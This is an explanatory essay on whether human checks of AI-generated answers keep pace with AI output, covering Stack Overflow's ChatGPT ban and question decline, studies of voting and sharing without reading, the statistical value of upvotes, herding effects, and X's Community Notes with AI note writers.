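# Whether human checking of AI-generated answers scales

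## What a human check on an AI answer consists of

When an AI system produces an answer, a person often decides whether it gets used. On a question-and-answer site, people vote on the answer or accept it. In a company, an employee may click "approve", and in a software project someone merges it into the shared code. In each case, the person approves the answer, passing it on as good enough. Verification is narrower and means finding out whether the answer is correct, rather than whether it looks good. A person can approve an answer without verifying it, and the approval alone doesn't show whether they did.

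Within a week of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, was receiving more ChatGPT answers than its volunteer moderators could handle. The moderators temporarily banned them, and by 6 December Willison (2022) had quoted their explanation on his weblog. According to the full announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Temporary policy* (2022), ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good". Thousands were posted because they took very little effort to produce, many by people who had neither the expertise nor the willingness to check them first. Somebody who knew the subject often had to read an answer in detail to establish that it was bad.

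The moderators chose to act against users instead of individual posts, and to sanction anyone they believed was still using ChatGPT, even if the posts "would otherwise be acceptable". In effect, they judged answers by their source instead of trying to check their correctness faster, presumably because the source took less work to determine.

### What happened on the site afterwards

Members supported the rule. Its announcement received 5,249 more upvotes than downvotes, the highest score on record in the network's policy forum, according to *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026). The company behind the site then overruled it and largely stopped moderators from removing answers just because an AI had written them. Moderators went on strike in June 2023, partly over AI policy. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025), a study of the strike, also lists new restrictions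 on access to the site's data among their grievances. Quality control depended on volunteers' time and weakened when they withdrew it. Scholtz and colleagues found a dip in the number of questions closed during the strike, which lasted until August, and a moderator's screenshot showed a backlog of flags, the reports that users file about bad posts.

The ban stayed in force after the strike. As of July, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) bans all generative AI, including its use to reword an answer that a person wrote. The stated reason is still that such tools get too few answers right. Moderators first wrote that about the ChatGPT of 2022, and models have improved a great deal since. Their other argument holds up better, because reading an answer in detail takes an expert's time whether or not the answer is wrong.

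New questions on Stack Overflow have almost stopped. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took monthly counts from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, the network's public query tool. Users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, the peak month, 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. AI can't explain the whole decline, since the count had nearly halved before ChatGPT was released, and Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, cautions against attributing even the later fall to AI alone. The decline is clear, but the exact counts depend on the query date. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, but the count for that month was 1,175 when Cornelißen checked in October, perhaps because the tool leaves out deleted questions.

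A site with so few questions might seem easy to check. There are some reasons to think otherwise:

- The remaining questions are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, a 2026 paper that used an AI classifier to grade difficulty, put basic questions at about 33% of the total before generative AI and under 7% three years later.
- The people answering have changed. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users until November 2023. Those who had mostly asked questions began to post more answers. Their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's more closely, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Those who had mostly answered posted less.
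- Experts are leaving. The News International (2026), in *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds*, reported on a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which high-reputation users withdrew at an accelerating rate.

None of these studies measured checking itself. But any check that needs an expert to read the answer is harder to carry out when questions are harder and there are fewer experts.

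Much of the checking has moved elsewhere. In an October 2026 statement that appears in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company reported that 64% of respondents to its developer survey visit the site less for simple questions, and that some developers now go there to verify what an AI told them. When the same survey asked how far people trust AI output at work, 48% of 14,304 respondents chose "when I can easily verify the output" (Stack Overflow, 2026). Those people mostly check alone. Cornelißen observes that an exchange with an AI agent is private, so no later reader adds a downvote or a comment that the solution stopped working in version 3.

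### What the check assumes

The moderators' complaint more or less lists the conditions for a human check to work. Somebody has to read the answer and be able to tell whether it is right, and people have to read answers as fast as the AI produces them.

A human check on an AI answer requires careful reading, relevant knowledge and time, and any of these can be missing on its own. An upvote takes one click whether the voter studied the answer or glanced at its formatting, so a site can collect plenty of votes with very little reading behind them. A conscientious reader without the right knowledge can go through every line and still pass a wrong answer. AI text makes this worse, because clumsy writing and half-finished code used to give readers some warning that the author didn't know the subject, and a fluent wrong answer gives none. Even if a site has many willing experts, their hours are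 limited.

The last assumption held for a long time without much help, because answers took a long time to write. In an example with invented figures, a person needs thirty minutes to write an answer and an expert needs ten to check it, so an hour of writing yields two answers that take twenty minutes to check. If an AI cuts the writing time to one minute, an hour yields sixty answers that take ten hours to check, thirty times as long as before. The time needed to write an answer probably also kept out some uninformed ones, since few people would spend half an hour on a subject they knew nothing about.

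Making answers easier to produce does no harm if checking them becomes easier at the same rate. In the case the moderators described, checking did not keep up, and the person posting had no reason to care because somebody else had to do it.

### Upvotes, acceptances, approvals and merges

Each kind of approval comes from different people, and others read different things into it.

Upvotes come from users with enough reputation, the points they earn when others like their posts. Scholtz and colleagues report that an upvote on Stack Overflow requires 15 points, which 55% of active users have, and a downvote requires 125, which 38% have, so more users can upvote an answer than downvote it. Since Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010), the purpose of voting has always been to move good content to the top and wrong content to the bottom. Stack Overflow adds in its help page on voting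 that the more people vote on a post, the more certain later visitors can be of its quality.

That last claim depends on why people vote. According to the same help page, an upvote signals that a post is "interesting, well-researched, and useful" and is also a good way to thank the author. The page doesn't list correctness as a reason to upvote, although it does list wrong information as a reason to downvote. A reader can therefore upvote to thank the author, as the page intends, without checking whether the post is correct.

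The person who asked the question decides which answer to accept. Under the heading *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, Stack Overflow explains that the answer worked for that person, and warns that askers might not change their choice when a better answer arrives later. Microsoft's question site has the same rule and also warns that an accepted answer is not always the best one. The asker is an odd choice of judge because they are known to have lacked the answer, but an asker with a programming problem can often run the code and see whether the error goes away, which many voters never do. That test is real evidence, though only about one case on one machine. Acceptance also matters more on some sites than on others. According to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, most sites in the network pin the accepted answer to the top, where later visitors read it first, but Stack Overflow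 does not.

Approvals and merges are used mainly in workplaces and software projects. A contributor, or an AI agent, proposes a change to the code. A reviewer clicks "approve", and someone with permission to alter the shared code merges the change into it. Colleagues usually take the approval to mean that the reviewer read the change and found no reason to stop it, and the merge to mean that the project has accepted it. Office approvals work in much the same way, as when an employee signs off on a drafted reply to a customer. A popular answer may have hundreds of voters, but only one or two people make these decisions, and if they approve something without reading it, there may be no later reviewer to notice.

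### Four rates and a formula

Four quantities describe how well any of these checks is working:

- The reading rate, *r*, is the share of votes or approvals that people give after they have read the content.
- The error rate, *e*, is the share of answers that are wrong before anyone checks them.
- The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer who looks at them rejects.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that a reviewer wrongly rejects.

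Take the simplest arrangement, in which each of *N* answers gets one decision and reviewers wave through whatever they haven't read. Then *N* × *e* answers are wrong. Reviewers read a share *r* of those and reject a share *d* of what they read, so they stop *N* × *e* × *r* × *d* of them. The number of wrong answers that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *d*)

In an invented example, a site receives 1,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong. Reviewers read 27% of the answers before passing them and catch half of the errors in what they read. Researchers have measured that 27% rate among real voters, as the next section describes. The number of answers then doubles, while the reviewers read as many as before.

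| | 1,000 answers | 2,000 answers, same readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Answers that someone reads | 270 | 270 |
| Reading rate | 27% | 13.5% |
| Wrong answers among those read | 27 | 27 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 86.5 | 186.5 |

About 87 of 100 errors pass review at first, and about 187 of 200 pass when the number of errors doubles. The reviewers do the same amount of work and catch the same number of errors in both cases, so a manager who counted only catches would not see that 100 more errors were getting through.

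Even the check in the first column is weak. About 8.8% of the answers that pass are wrong, compared with 10% with no check. If reviewers caught every error in the answers they read, 73 of the 100 wrong answers would still pass, because nobody reads the others. If they read everything but still caught only half the errors, 50 would pass. Halving the AI's error rate without changing the review would leave about 43, because it would also reduce errors in the answers that nobody reads.

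The formula assumes that reading and catching are independent, and that reviewers read right and wrong answers at the same rate. Real reviewers may not behave that way. If wrong answers look suspicious, reviewers will read more of them. With a reading rate of 40% among wrong answers, 80 of the 100 pass. If reviewers skip the long and difficult answers, and most of the errors are in those, the reading rate among wrong answers might be 10%, and 95 pass. The moderators' description of ChatGPT's answers suggests the second case, or at least gives no reason to expect the first, because answers that look good don't attract suspicion. A reviewer told to read everything may also start to skim, which raises *r* but lowers *d*, so the number of errors that pass may hardly change.

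False alarms don't appear in the formula, but they take up reviewers' time and try authors' patience. Suppose the reviewers in the first column wrongly reject 10% of correct answers. They would reject about 24 of the 243 correct answers they read, while catching 13 or 14 wrong ones. Nearly two thirds of their rejections would be mistakes, because correct answers are so much more common than wrong ones. That share rises as the AI's error rate falls.

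## Finding out whether people read before they vote

Measuring how often people read before they vote requires a record of what they did beforehand. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, collected such a record on Reddit, a site where users post links, pictures and text and vote on each other's posts. Their 309 volunteers installed a browser extension that logged every click, page load and vote they made on the site from August 2015 to July 2016.

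Reddit presents posts as a list of headlines, and users can vote from the list without opening anything. The researchers checked whether each voter had first opened the post's content or its comments. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, and for 30,421 of them (73%) they had opened neither. The other 27% equals the reading rate only if participants read every post they opened.

Voters varied a lot in how often they opened the content before voting. About 31% did so less than a fifth of the time, 17% did so at least four fifths of the time, and the rest were spread fairly evenly in between. The researchers expected frequent voters to skip the content more often, because opening it takes effort, but found no correlation (R² = 0.06, so the number of votes a person cast explained about 6% of the variation). Discounting the votes of the most active users would therefore probably not have helped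 much.

The participants were not a random sample. In *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit*, Glenski and Weninger (2017) say they recruited the same panel through Reddit posts, links from web surveys and students at their own university. Only 186 of the 309 participants had interacted with posts at least ten times. The extension also recorded only what people did on Reddit while signed in, so someone who read an article on the newspaper's own site and later upvoted it on Reddit would count as not having looked at it.

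A larger problem is that the 73% figure can't simply be applied to question-and-answer sites, where voters can read the full answer on the page without clicking. The closest equivalent on Reddit is a comment, which people also read in place. Participants cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts, but the figure excludes votes on comments. It is probably a better guide to a review queue that lists titles with an "approve" button beside each.

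### Links that people share without opening

Sharing a link, like voting, passes something on to other people, and researchers have better data on sharing. In *Social Clicks*, Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues (2016) tracked links to five news organisations on Twitter for a month in 2015. They estimated that 59% of the links were never clicked on Twitter. The figure was 22% before they corrected for the many rarely shared links missing from their sample.

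People often misquote the 59%. StatsChat's *Read me first?* (2018) cites a tweet in which the Newseum Institute concluded that most people don't read an article before they share it. The figure is the percentage of links that went unclicked, and most of those links were obscure, so they made up only 15% of all shares. It also doesn't show what the sharers had read, since many may have found the article somewhere other than Twitter.

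In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar and colleagues (2024) examined over 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had shared about 75% of the forwarded links without clicking on them. Politically extreme content and content that matched the user's own politics got more of these shares. In Penn State's announcement of the study, the researchers suggest that people tend to read only the headline and the blurb.

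The similarity between 73% and 75% may be a coincidence, since one figure counts votes and the other counts shares. But in both cases people could see the headline and open the full text with one click, and most didn't open it.

### Clicks on the sources of AI answers

People can usually read an AI answer without clicking anything, and its links lead to sources. Source clicks are therefore evidence of whether people check the answer against something else, but weak evidence of whether they read it.

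Google users rarely click on the sources cited in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries of search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. When a summary appeared, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found in the same data that the difference held after they adjusted for the type of query and each person's habits. They could match only the first three cited sources, and they collected the summaries in April, so some panellists may have seen different ones.

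An experiment suggests that the summaries cause the drop. In January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen gave US volunteers a browser extension that hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). Among searches that triggered a summary, 72% ended without a click to an outside site when people could see the summary, and 54% when the extension hid it. The two groups gave their searches similar ratings.

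The best figures for chatbots come from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026). On US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, a visit to an outside site followed 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The ChatGPT figure rose to 13.6% when the household was browsing developer or technical sites around the same time. This is the closest measure in these data of programmers checking an answer. About 74% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in the ten months.

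Many of those sessions may have contained no link to follow. Similarweb, a firm that sells tracking tools, estimated that only 6.8% of ChatGPT answers in May 2026 included a citation, according to Search Engine Journal. The 5.4% is therefore not the share of readers who open a source when they are given one.

*Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey for a British publishers' association in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. That is close to the 26% of American households that did so at least once in ten months. If the respondents meant that they sometimes click, the survey may well be consistent with the logs, in which case a typical answer still goes unchecked.

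None of these studies recorded whether people had read an AI answer before voting on it or approving it. An operator needs to know how often they do, and neither the Reddit figure nor the rate of source clicks can substitute for that number. The operator has to measure it on the site or queue in question.

### What an operator can measure

Four signals are fairly easy to log, and each of them puts some people in the wrong group.

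| Signal | Readers it misses | Non-readers it counts as readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening the answer | People who read it in an email, a preview or on another device | People who open it and glance at it |
| Time before the vote | People who read it on an earlier visit | People who leave the page open and do something else |
| Scrolling | People whose screen shows the whole answer | People who scroll past it to the next one |
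| Clicking on a source | People who know the subject, or who run the code instead | People who open the source but don't compare it with the answer |

The browser can record most of this. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for laboratory studies that records scrolling, clicks, tab switches and the text under the mouse pointer. Researchers can use these records to work out how long somebody stayed on a page. A site that hides part of a long answer behind a "show more" button can also log whether readers open it, much as the Reddit study did.

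Combining the signals helps, but it still leaves many errors. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Microsoft, which was to tell whether a search had succeeded when the answer was already on the results page. Users who didn't click might have been satisfied or might have given up, and time and scrolling were informative only in context. The researchers built a measure from human judgements and tested it on 6,904 labelled queries. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 overall and 0.68 for queries that users had abandoned, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A successful search is not the same as reading, but a site that infers reading from the same signals should expect errors too.

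The time someone takes to vote is most useful for showing that they didn't read the whole answer. If almost nobody reads more than 600 words a minute, a vote cast less than a minute after a 600-word answer appears almost certainly didn't follow a full reading. An ordinary reader, at an assumed 240 words a minute, would need two and a half minutes, but that would be a harsh cut-off because some people read faster.

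Suppose the answer has 200 upvotes, of which 110 arrived within a minute of the answer appearing on the voter's screen, 40 between one minute and two and a half, and 50 later. If reading the whole answer takes at least a minute, at most 90 of the voters (45%) read it all. A cut-off of two and a half minutes lowers that limit to 25%, but it may exclude some quick readers among the 40 in the middle. Both cut-offs rest on assumed reading speeds, so an operator should report the speed used next to the result.

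A few details affect the count:

- The clock should run only while the answer is on the screen, and should add up all visits by the same account. Otherwise a person who read the answer yesterday and came back to upvote it looks like a non-reader.
- Several answers on one page share the reader's time. Somebody who upvotes three 600-word answers after a minute and a half has had time for one and a half of them, even at 600 words a minute.
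- Downvotes need a separate count. An expert may see a fatal mistake in the first sentence and have no reason to go on, whereas passing an answer as correct requires reading all of it.
- Code usually takes longer to read than prose, so the one-minute minimum is lenient for programming answers.

The result is an upper limit, because some of the 90 slower voters may have been doing something else, and even a long time on the page is weak evidence of careful checking. A more direct test would ask a few randomly chosen voters a short question about the answer's content right after they vote. But those voters would then know somebody was watching and might behave differently the next time.

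### Prompts to read first

The best-known attempt to change this behaviour was a prompt that Twitter began testing in June 2020, which appeared when a user was about to retweet an article without having opened the link. TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* quotes Twitter's findings that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that opening an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Some people opened the article and then decided against retweeting it.

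These are relative increases, and Twitter's summary gave no starting rate. A rise of 33% could take the share of people who open an article first from 15% to 20%, or from 60% to 80%. According to its description in the University of Stirling's *Are you sure you want to share that?*, Twitter judged whether people had read an article only by their recent clicks on Twitter, so those who had read it elsewhere saw the prompt too.

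It is unclear whether the effect lasted. Twitter announced its results about three months after the test began, and planned to make the prompt smaller once a user had seen it. Facebook added a similar prompt in 2021. The review *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) calls the longer-term effect of such prompts questionable and still understudied. Independent trials of a read-first prompt are hard to find.

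Researchers have tested related prompts more thoroughly, especially ones that ask people to think about whether a headline is accurate. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes a pooled analysis in which these prompts improved people's choice of what to share. The effect was small and didn't appear in every experiment, and it seemed stronger when several prompts came close together. It is again uncertain how long the effect lasts. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), between 66% and 78% of the participants who had chosen to share a piece of disinformation still shared it after a prompt, depending on the type of prompt. These experiments measured what people shared but not whether they read it first.

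A bigger obstacle doesn't necessarily work better. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) reports that Twitter also tried making users add a comment before they could share a post, with limited success. In a simulation by researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2025), people shared less when sharing took more effort, but the quality of what they shared didn't necessarily improve. Quality rose when the researchers added a short quiz to the simulation, but a field test is still to come.

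The trial closest to AI answers is *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), which added a step before some participants could see a language model's answer on topics where they were better than the model. Those participants clicked to see the answer less often, and the time people spent on each question generally didn't change significantly. The trial aimed to reduce reliance on the model, so it can't show whether a prompt would make people read an AI answer before approving it. The Twitter figures can't show that either, because they concern news links.

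An operator who tries such a prompt should track the number of votes as well as the reading rate. Suppose 27 of 100 voters read an answer before voting, and a prompt changes the behaviour of 24 of the other 73. If those 24 now read first, the reading rate rises to 51%. If they stop voting instead, it rises to 36%, because 27 of the remaining 76 voters read the answer, even though nobody reads more than before. Showing the prompt to a random half of voters would separate the two effects, and running the test for several months would show whether people learn to dismiss the prompt.

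## What a vote count says about an answer's quality

An upvote is evidence that an answer is correct only if correct answers get upvotes more often than wrong ones. People who vote without reading make that difference smaller, because they can respond only to an answer's look and tone.

### How much one upvote is worth

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each upvote multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a ratio. That ratio is the rate at which voters upvote correct answers divided by the rate at which they upvote wrong ones.

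In an invented example, people who read an answer upvote it 80% of the time if it is correct and 30% of the time if it is wrong. People who haven't read it upvote anything polished 70% of the time. Everyone who doesn't upvote downvotes. If every voter has read the answer, each upvote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 80/30, or about 2.67, so three upvotes raise even odds to about 19 to 1.

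Now suppose that only 27% of the voters read, which is roughly what Glenski and colleagues found for posts on Reddit. The share of voters who upvote is then

- for a correct answer, 0.27 × 0.80 + 0.73 × 0.70 = 0.727
- for a wrong answer, 0.27 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.70 = 0.592

Each upvote now multiplies the odds by only 1.23. This table shows the same calculation for other reading rates, starting from even odds and assuming independent votes and no downvotes.

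| Voters who read | Upvote a correct answer | Upvote a wrong answer | Each upvote multiplies the odds by | Upvotes needed for 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | about 3 |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 1.50 | about 7 |
| 27% | 73% | 59% | 1.23 | about 15 |
| 13.5% | 71% | 65% | 1.10 | about 30 |
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | no number is enough |

On a site where 90% of answers are correct, the odds that an answer is correct start at 9 to 1, and four upvotes at a reading rate of 27% are enough to reach 20 to 1. Most of that confidence comes from the site's record rather than the votes.

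Many sites show only a net score, the upvotes minus the downvotes, which loses more information. At a reading rate of 27%, a downvote divides the odds that an answer is correct by about 1.5, so it counts for more than an upvote. Starting from even odds, an answer with five upvotes and no downvotes has a score of 5, and the odds are 2.8 to 1 that it is correct. An answer with 15 upvotes and 10 downvotes also has a score of 5, but the odds are about 2.5 to 1 that it is wrong, because wrong answers get roughly 60% approval in this example. An operator who wants to learn from the votes should at least keep the two counts separate.

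### Why a larger crowd doesn't fix it

The usual case for trusting a high vote count goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

Both conditions can fail here. At a reading rate of 27%, 59% of voters upvote a wrong answer, so a larger crowd makes it more certain that the answer will end up with a positive score. With these figures, wrong answers tend to finish below zero only if more than half of the voters read. Somebody who knew the usual rates could still tell 73% approval from 59% after a few hundred votes, but only if the votes were independent.

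Even a modest correlation between votes severely limits how much information they provide. Suppose that any two votes on an answer have a correlation of 0.1 beyond what the answer's correctness explains. By the standard formula for correlated samples, *n* such votes carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + 0.1 × (*n* − 1)) independent ones. A hundred votes are then equivalent to about nine independent votes, a thousand to just under ten, and no number of votes to more than ten. If each independent upvote multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1.23, ten of them raise even odds to about 8 to 1. As a rough guide, then, an answer on this site that started at even odds could never reach 20 to 1, however many upvotes it received.

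Some of the dependence between votes exists before anyone sees a score. Voters who haven't read an answer all respond to its formatting and confident tone, so if one is fooled, others probably will be too.

A vote count can also mislead because voters see how earlier voters voted. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described the purest case in 1992 and called it an informational cascade. In their model, each person has a private hint about the right choice and can see what earlier people chose, but not their hints. Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time, and the first two voters both get favourable hints and upvote. A third voter with an unfavourable hint would sensibly upvote too, because the two favourable hints outweigh it. The same goes for everyone afterwards, so the hundredth upvote adds no information. If the answer is wrong, the first two hints are both misleading 9% of the time,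 and those two hints are enough to start a long run of upvotes even though every voter chooses sensibly.

Voters are influenced by the score they see. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site where users rate each other's comments. They randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to start with one false upvote, one false downvote or no change. Compared with unchanged comments, those with a false upvote were 32% more likely to be upvoted by the next person who saw them, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted further downvotes but also corrective upvotes, and final scores didn't fall on average. Because the false votes were assigned at random, differences in comment quality can't explain these effects. The results suggest that users correct undeserved criticism more readily than undeserved praise, which is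 a concern when wrong answers are polished.

This effect, called herding, combines with position bias, the extra attention that items near the top of a list get. Participants in the Reddit study were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. Part of that gap may exist because the top posts are better. But who votes first is partly luck, and on a site that sorts by score, one early upvote moves an answer up the page, where more people see it and vote on it.

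### Accepted answers

An asker who has tried the answer gives better evidence than most voters do, but each question has only one asker. In the example above, one careful reader's verdict multiplies the odds by 2.67, and no other askers can add to that. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which askers on Stack Overflow were more likely to accept faster answers, regardless of their quality.

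Trying the code out also tests only what the asker thought to test. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, labelled 1,429 security-related answers on Stack Overflow and judged 644 of them (45%) insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones, and about twice as many views. Even among highly reputable users' posts, 34% were insecure. Some insecure answers may simply have been older, with more time to collect votes. Security is also hard for any crowd to judge, because insecure code usually runs and the person who tries it sees nothing wrong. Even so, a reader who chose the higher-scoring answer would often have chosen the less secure one.

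There is some evidence that acceptance still separates good answers from bad. Kim and colleagues found that, among people who had mostly asked questions and whose answers had become more AI-like, the share of answers accepted fell by about 2 percentage points at ChatGPT's release, from roughly 34%, and then kept falling. Among people who had mostly answered questions, the share rose by about 2 points. The first group hadn't moved towards hard questions, or questions that stayed unresolved, any more than the second had, and the number of rival answers had dropped for both. That leaves two possible explanations. Either the new answers contained more mistakes, or askers had come to prefer established contributors. If the new answers did contain more mistakes, askers were noticing at least some of them.

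The paper's appendix makes this less convincing. About 95% of users had posted fewer than ten times in the year before ChatGPT. Their answers became more AI-like by almost exactly the same amount, but their accepted share rose by about 5 points at the release, according to the sum of the published coefficients. If askers had been turning down AI-like answers because of their errors, we would expect this group's share to have fallen too. Askers may have distinguished good answers from bad ones when choosing which to accept, but the evidence for it is thin.

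### Votes by AI agents

On Moltbook, a social network where every participant is an AI agent, votes were an even weaker indicator of quality. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from early 2026. A post's upvotes had almost no correlation with its length (*r* = 0.06) or with whether it contained a link (*r* = 0.02). They correlated somewhat more with its number of comments (*r* = 0.32), which the researchers attributed to visibility. Posts got only one downvote for every 163 upvotes, whereas on Reddit downvotes usually make up 10% to 20% of all votes.

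Length and links are crude measures of quality, so the agents may still have been able to tell good posts from bad. A simpler explanation for their votes is that they mostly weren't trying to. Every half hour each agent ran through a checklist from the platform, and the advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the platform made it an explicit step in that checklist. An operator considering letting AI agents vote should probably worry more about the agents' instructions than about their ability to judge posts.

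### Changing how a site collects and counts votes

The simplest fix is to hide the score from each visitor until they have voted. A cascade can't form if nobody sees the earlier votes, and the false upvotes in the 2013 experiment would not have influenced later voters. But this also hides the score from visitors who only want to find the best answer, so a site might hide scores only for an answer's first day or its first 20 votes. Shuffling the order of new answers similarly counters position bias. It also lets the operator measure that bias, because when the order is random, any extra votes that answers get in the top position are due to the position.

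In the invented example, hiding the score and shuffling the order restore the independence that the table assumes, so 15 upvotes are again worth 20 to 1. But neither change makes voters read the answers, and those who respond to polish will still do so.

Weighting votes by whether the voter read the answer helps more. Suppose the operator of the example site can identify those voters and finds that four of the 15 upvotes came from readers. Those four alone give odds of about 50 to 1, better than all 15 gave when the operator couldn't tell readers from non-readers. If only two came from readers, the odds are about 7 to 1. The other votes add nothing in either case. Real signals of whether someone read an answer are much less reliable, as their error rates show, but even a rough sorting of voters would help.

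Sites can also weight people's votes by their record, but the effect depends heavily on what the record measures. Since September 2022, Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, has scored its raters by whether their ratings match the eventual verdict on a note, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that this gives people a reason to rate as they expect the majority to rate. A score meant to reward accuracy could therefore make votes more dependent on each other. Scoring raters on whether they catch errors the operator already knows about would avoid this problem, but it takes more work to set up.

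A site can also leave the voting alone and correct the counts afterwards. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to estimate how people would have voted if every answer had stood in the same place with the same earlier votes. They model the chance that a vote is positive as

*S*(*q* + λ*R* + ν*L* + β / (1 + *D*))

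Here *S* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *R* is the share of earlier votes that were positive, *L* is the answer's length relative to the others, and *D* is its place on the page, with 1 at the top. The researchers fit λ and β for each community from the order in which votes arrived. The remainder, *q*, is their estimate of the answer's quality.

In effect, a vote counts for more if it was harder to get. In a toy case, two answers each receive three upvotes, one while in first place and the other while in second. The model estimates a slightly higher quality for the answer in second place, 0.486 against 0.466. A vote against the prevailing opinion also counts for more than a vote that follows it.

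Liu and colleagues tested this on the 120 largest communities of StackExchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Because nobody knows the true quality of those answers, they used two substitutes: the tone of the comments under each answer and a helpfulness rating by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In 79% to 84% of the communities, depending on the measure, the adjusted ranking matched these more closely than the ranking by score did. The gains varied a lot. In the politics community, the ranking by score put a given pair of answers in the same order as GPT-4o's ranking about 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, and the adjustment raised that to about 63%. I converted these percentages from rank correlations of 0.08 and 0.26, and ties would change them slightly. In the forum where users discuss the rules of the code-golf site, the raw scores did slightly better than the adjusted ranking.

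A more basic limit is that the method assumes everyone who votes on an answer has read it. If many voters respond to polish instead, then *q*, the model's measure of quality, partly reflects polish. GPT-4o's ratings may also favor polish, and its input included the comments, so its ratings and *q* aren't independent measures of quality. The data also end in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

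### How Community Notes counts agreement

X's Community Notes instead gives the most weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows a note to the public only if it earns the status "Helpful".

The algorithm treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

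rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

It estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without X entering anyone's politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the viewpoint numbers still line up closely with left and right. The last part of the sum accounts for the support a note gets only because it suits one side. Only the note's helpfulness, which is the support that viewpoint can't explain, has to pass the threshold.

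In an invented example, two notes have 100 ratings each. Ninety left-leaning raters approve of the first note and ten right-leaning raters reject it, so its overall approval is 90%. Three quarters of the raters on each side approve of the second, so its overall approval is 75%. The algorithm, slightly simplified, gives both sides equal weight, so the second note ranks above the first, 75% to 50%, despite its lower overall approval.

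Some evidence suggests that the notes that pass are accurate. In a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, cited by X's own engineers, 97% were entirely accurate. But the rule also blocks good notes. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes false claims of a rigged count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Officials, the Associated Press and fact-checkers had disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed.

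Requiring agreement across viewpoints removes the dependence between votes that comes from shared politics, but raters on both sides can still trust the same neutral wording or skip the same source. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) offers a hint of this. On claims that were harder to check, raters complained slightly more often that a note missed key points, but no more often that it was incorrect or badly sourced. The paper's explanation is that the evidence on such claims tends to be incomplete, but raters may also not check thoroughly enough to find the errors.

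### AI note writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), written by a group that included X staff, proposed that AI systems write notes alongside people while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Early on, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In September 2026 six accounts wrote 55%, and DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that X runs all six.

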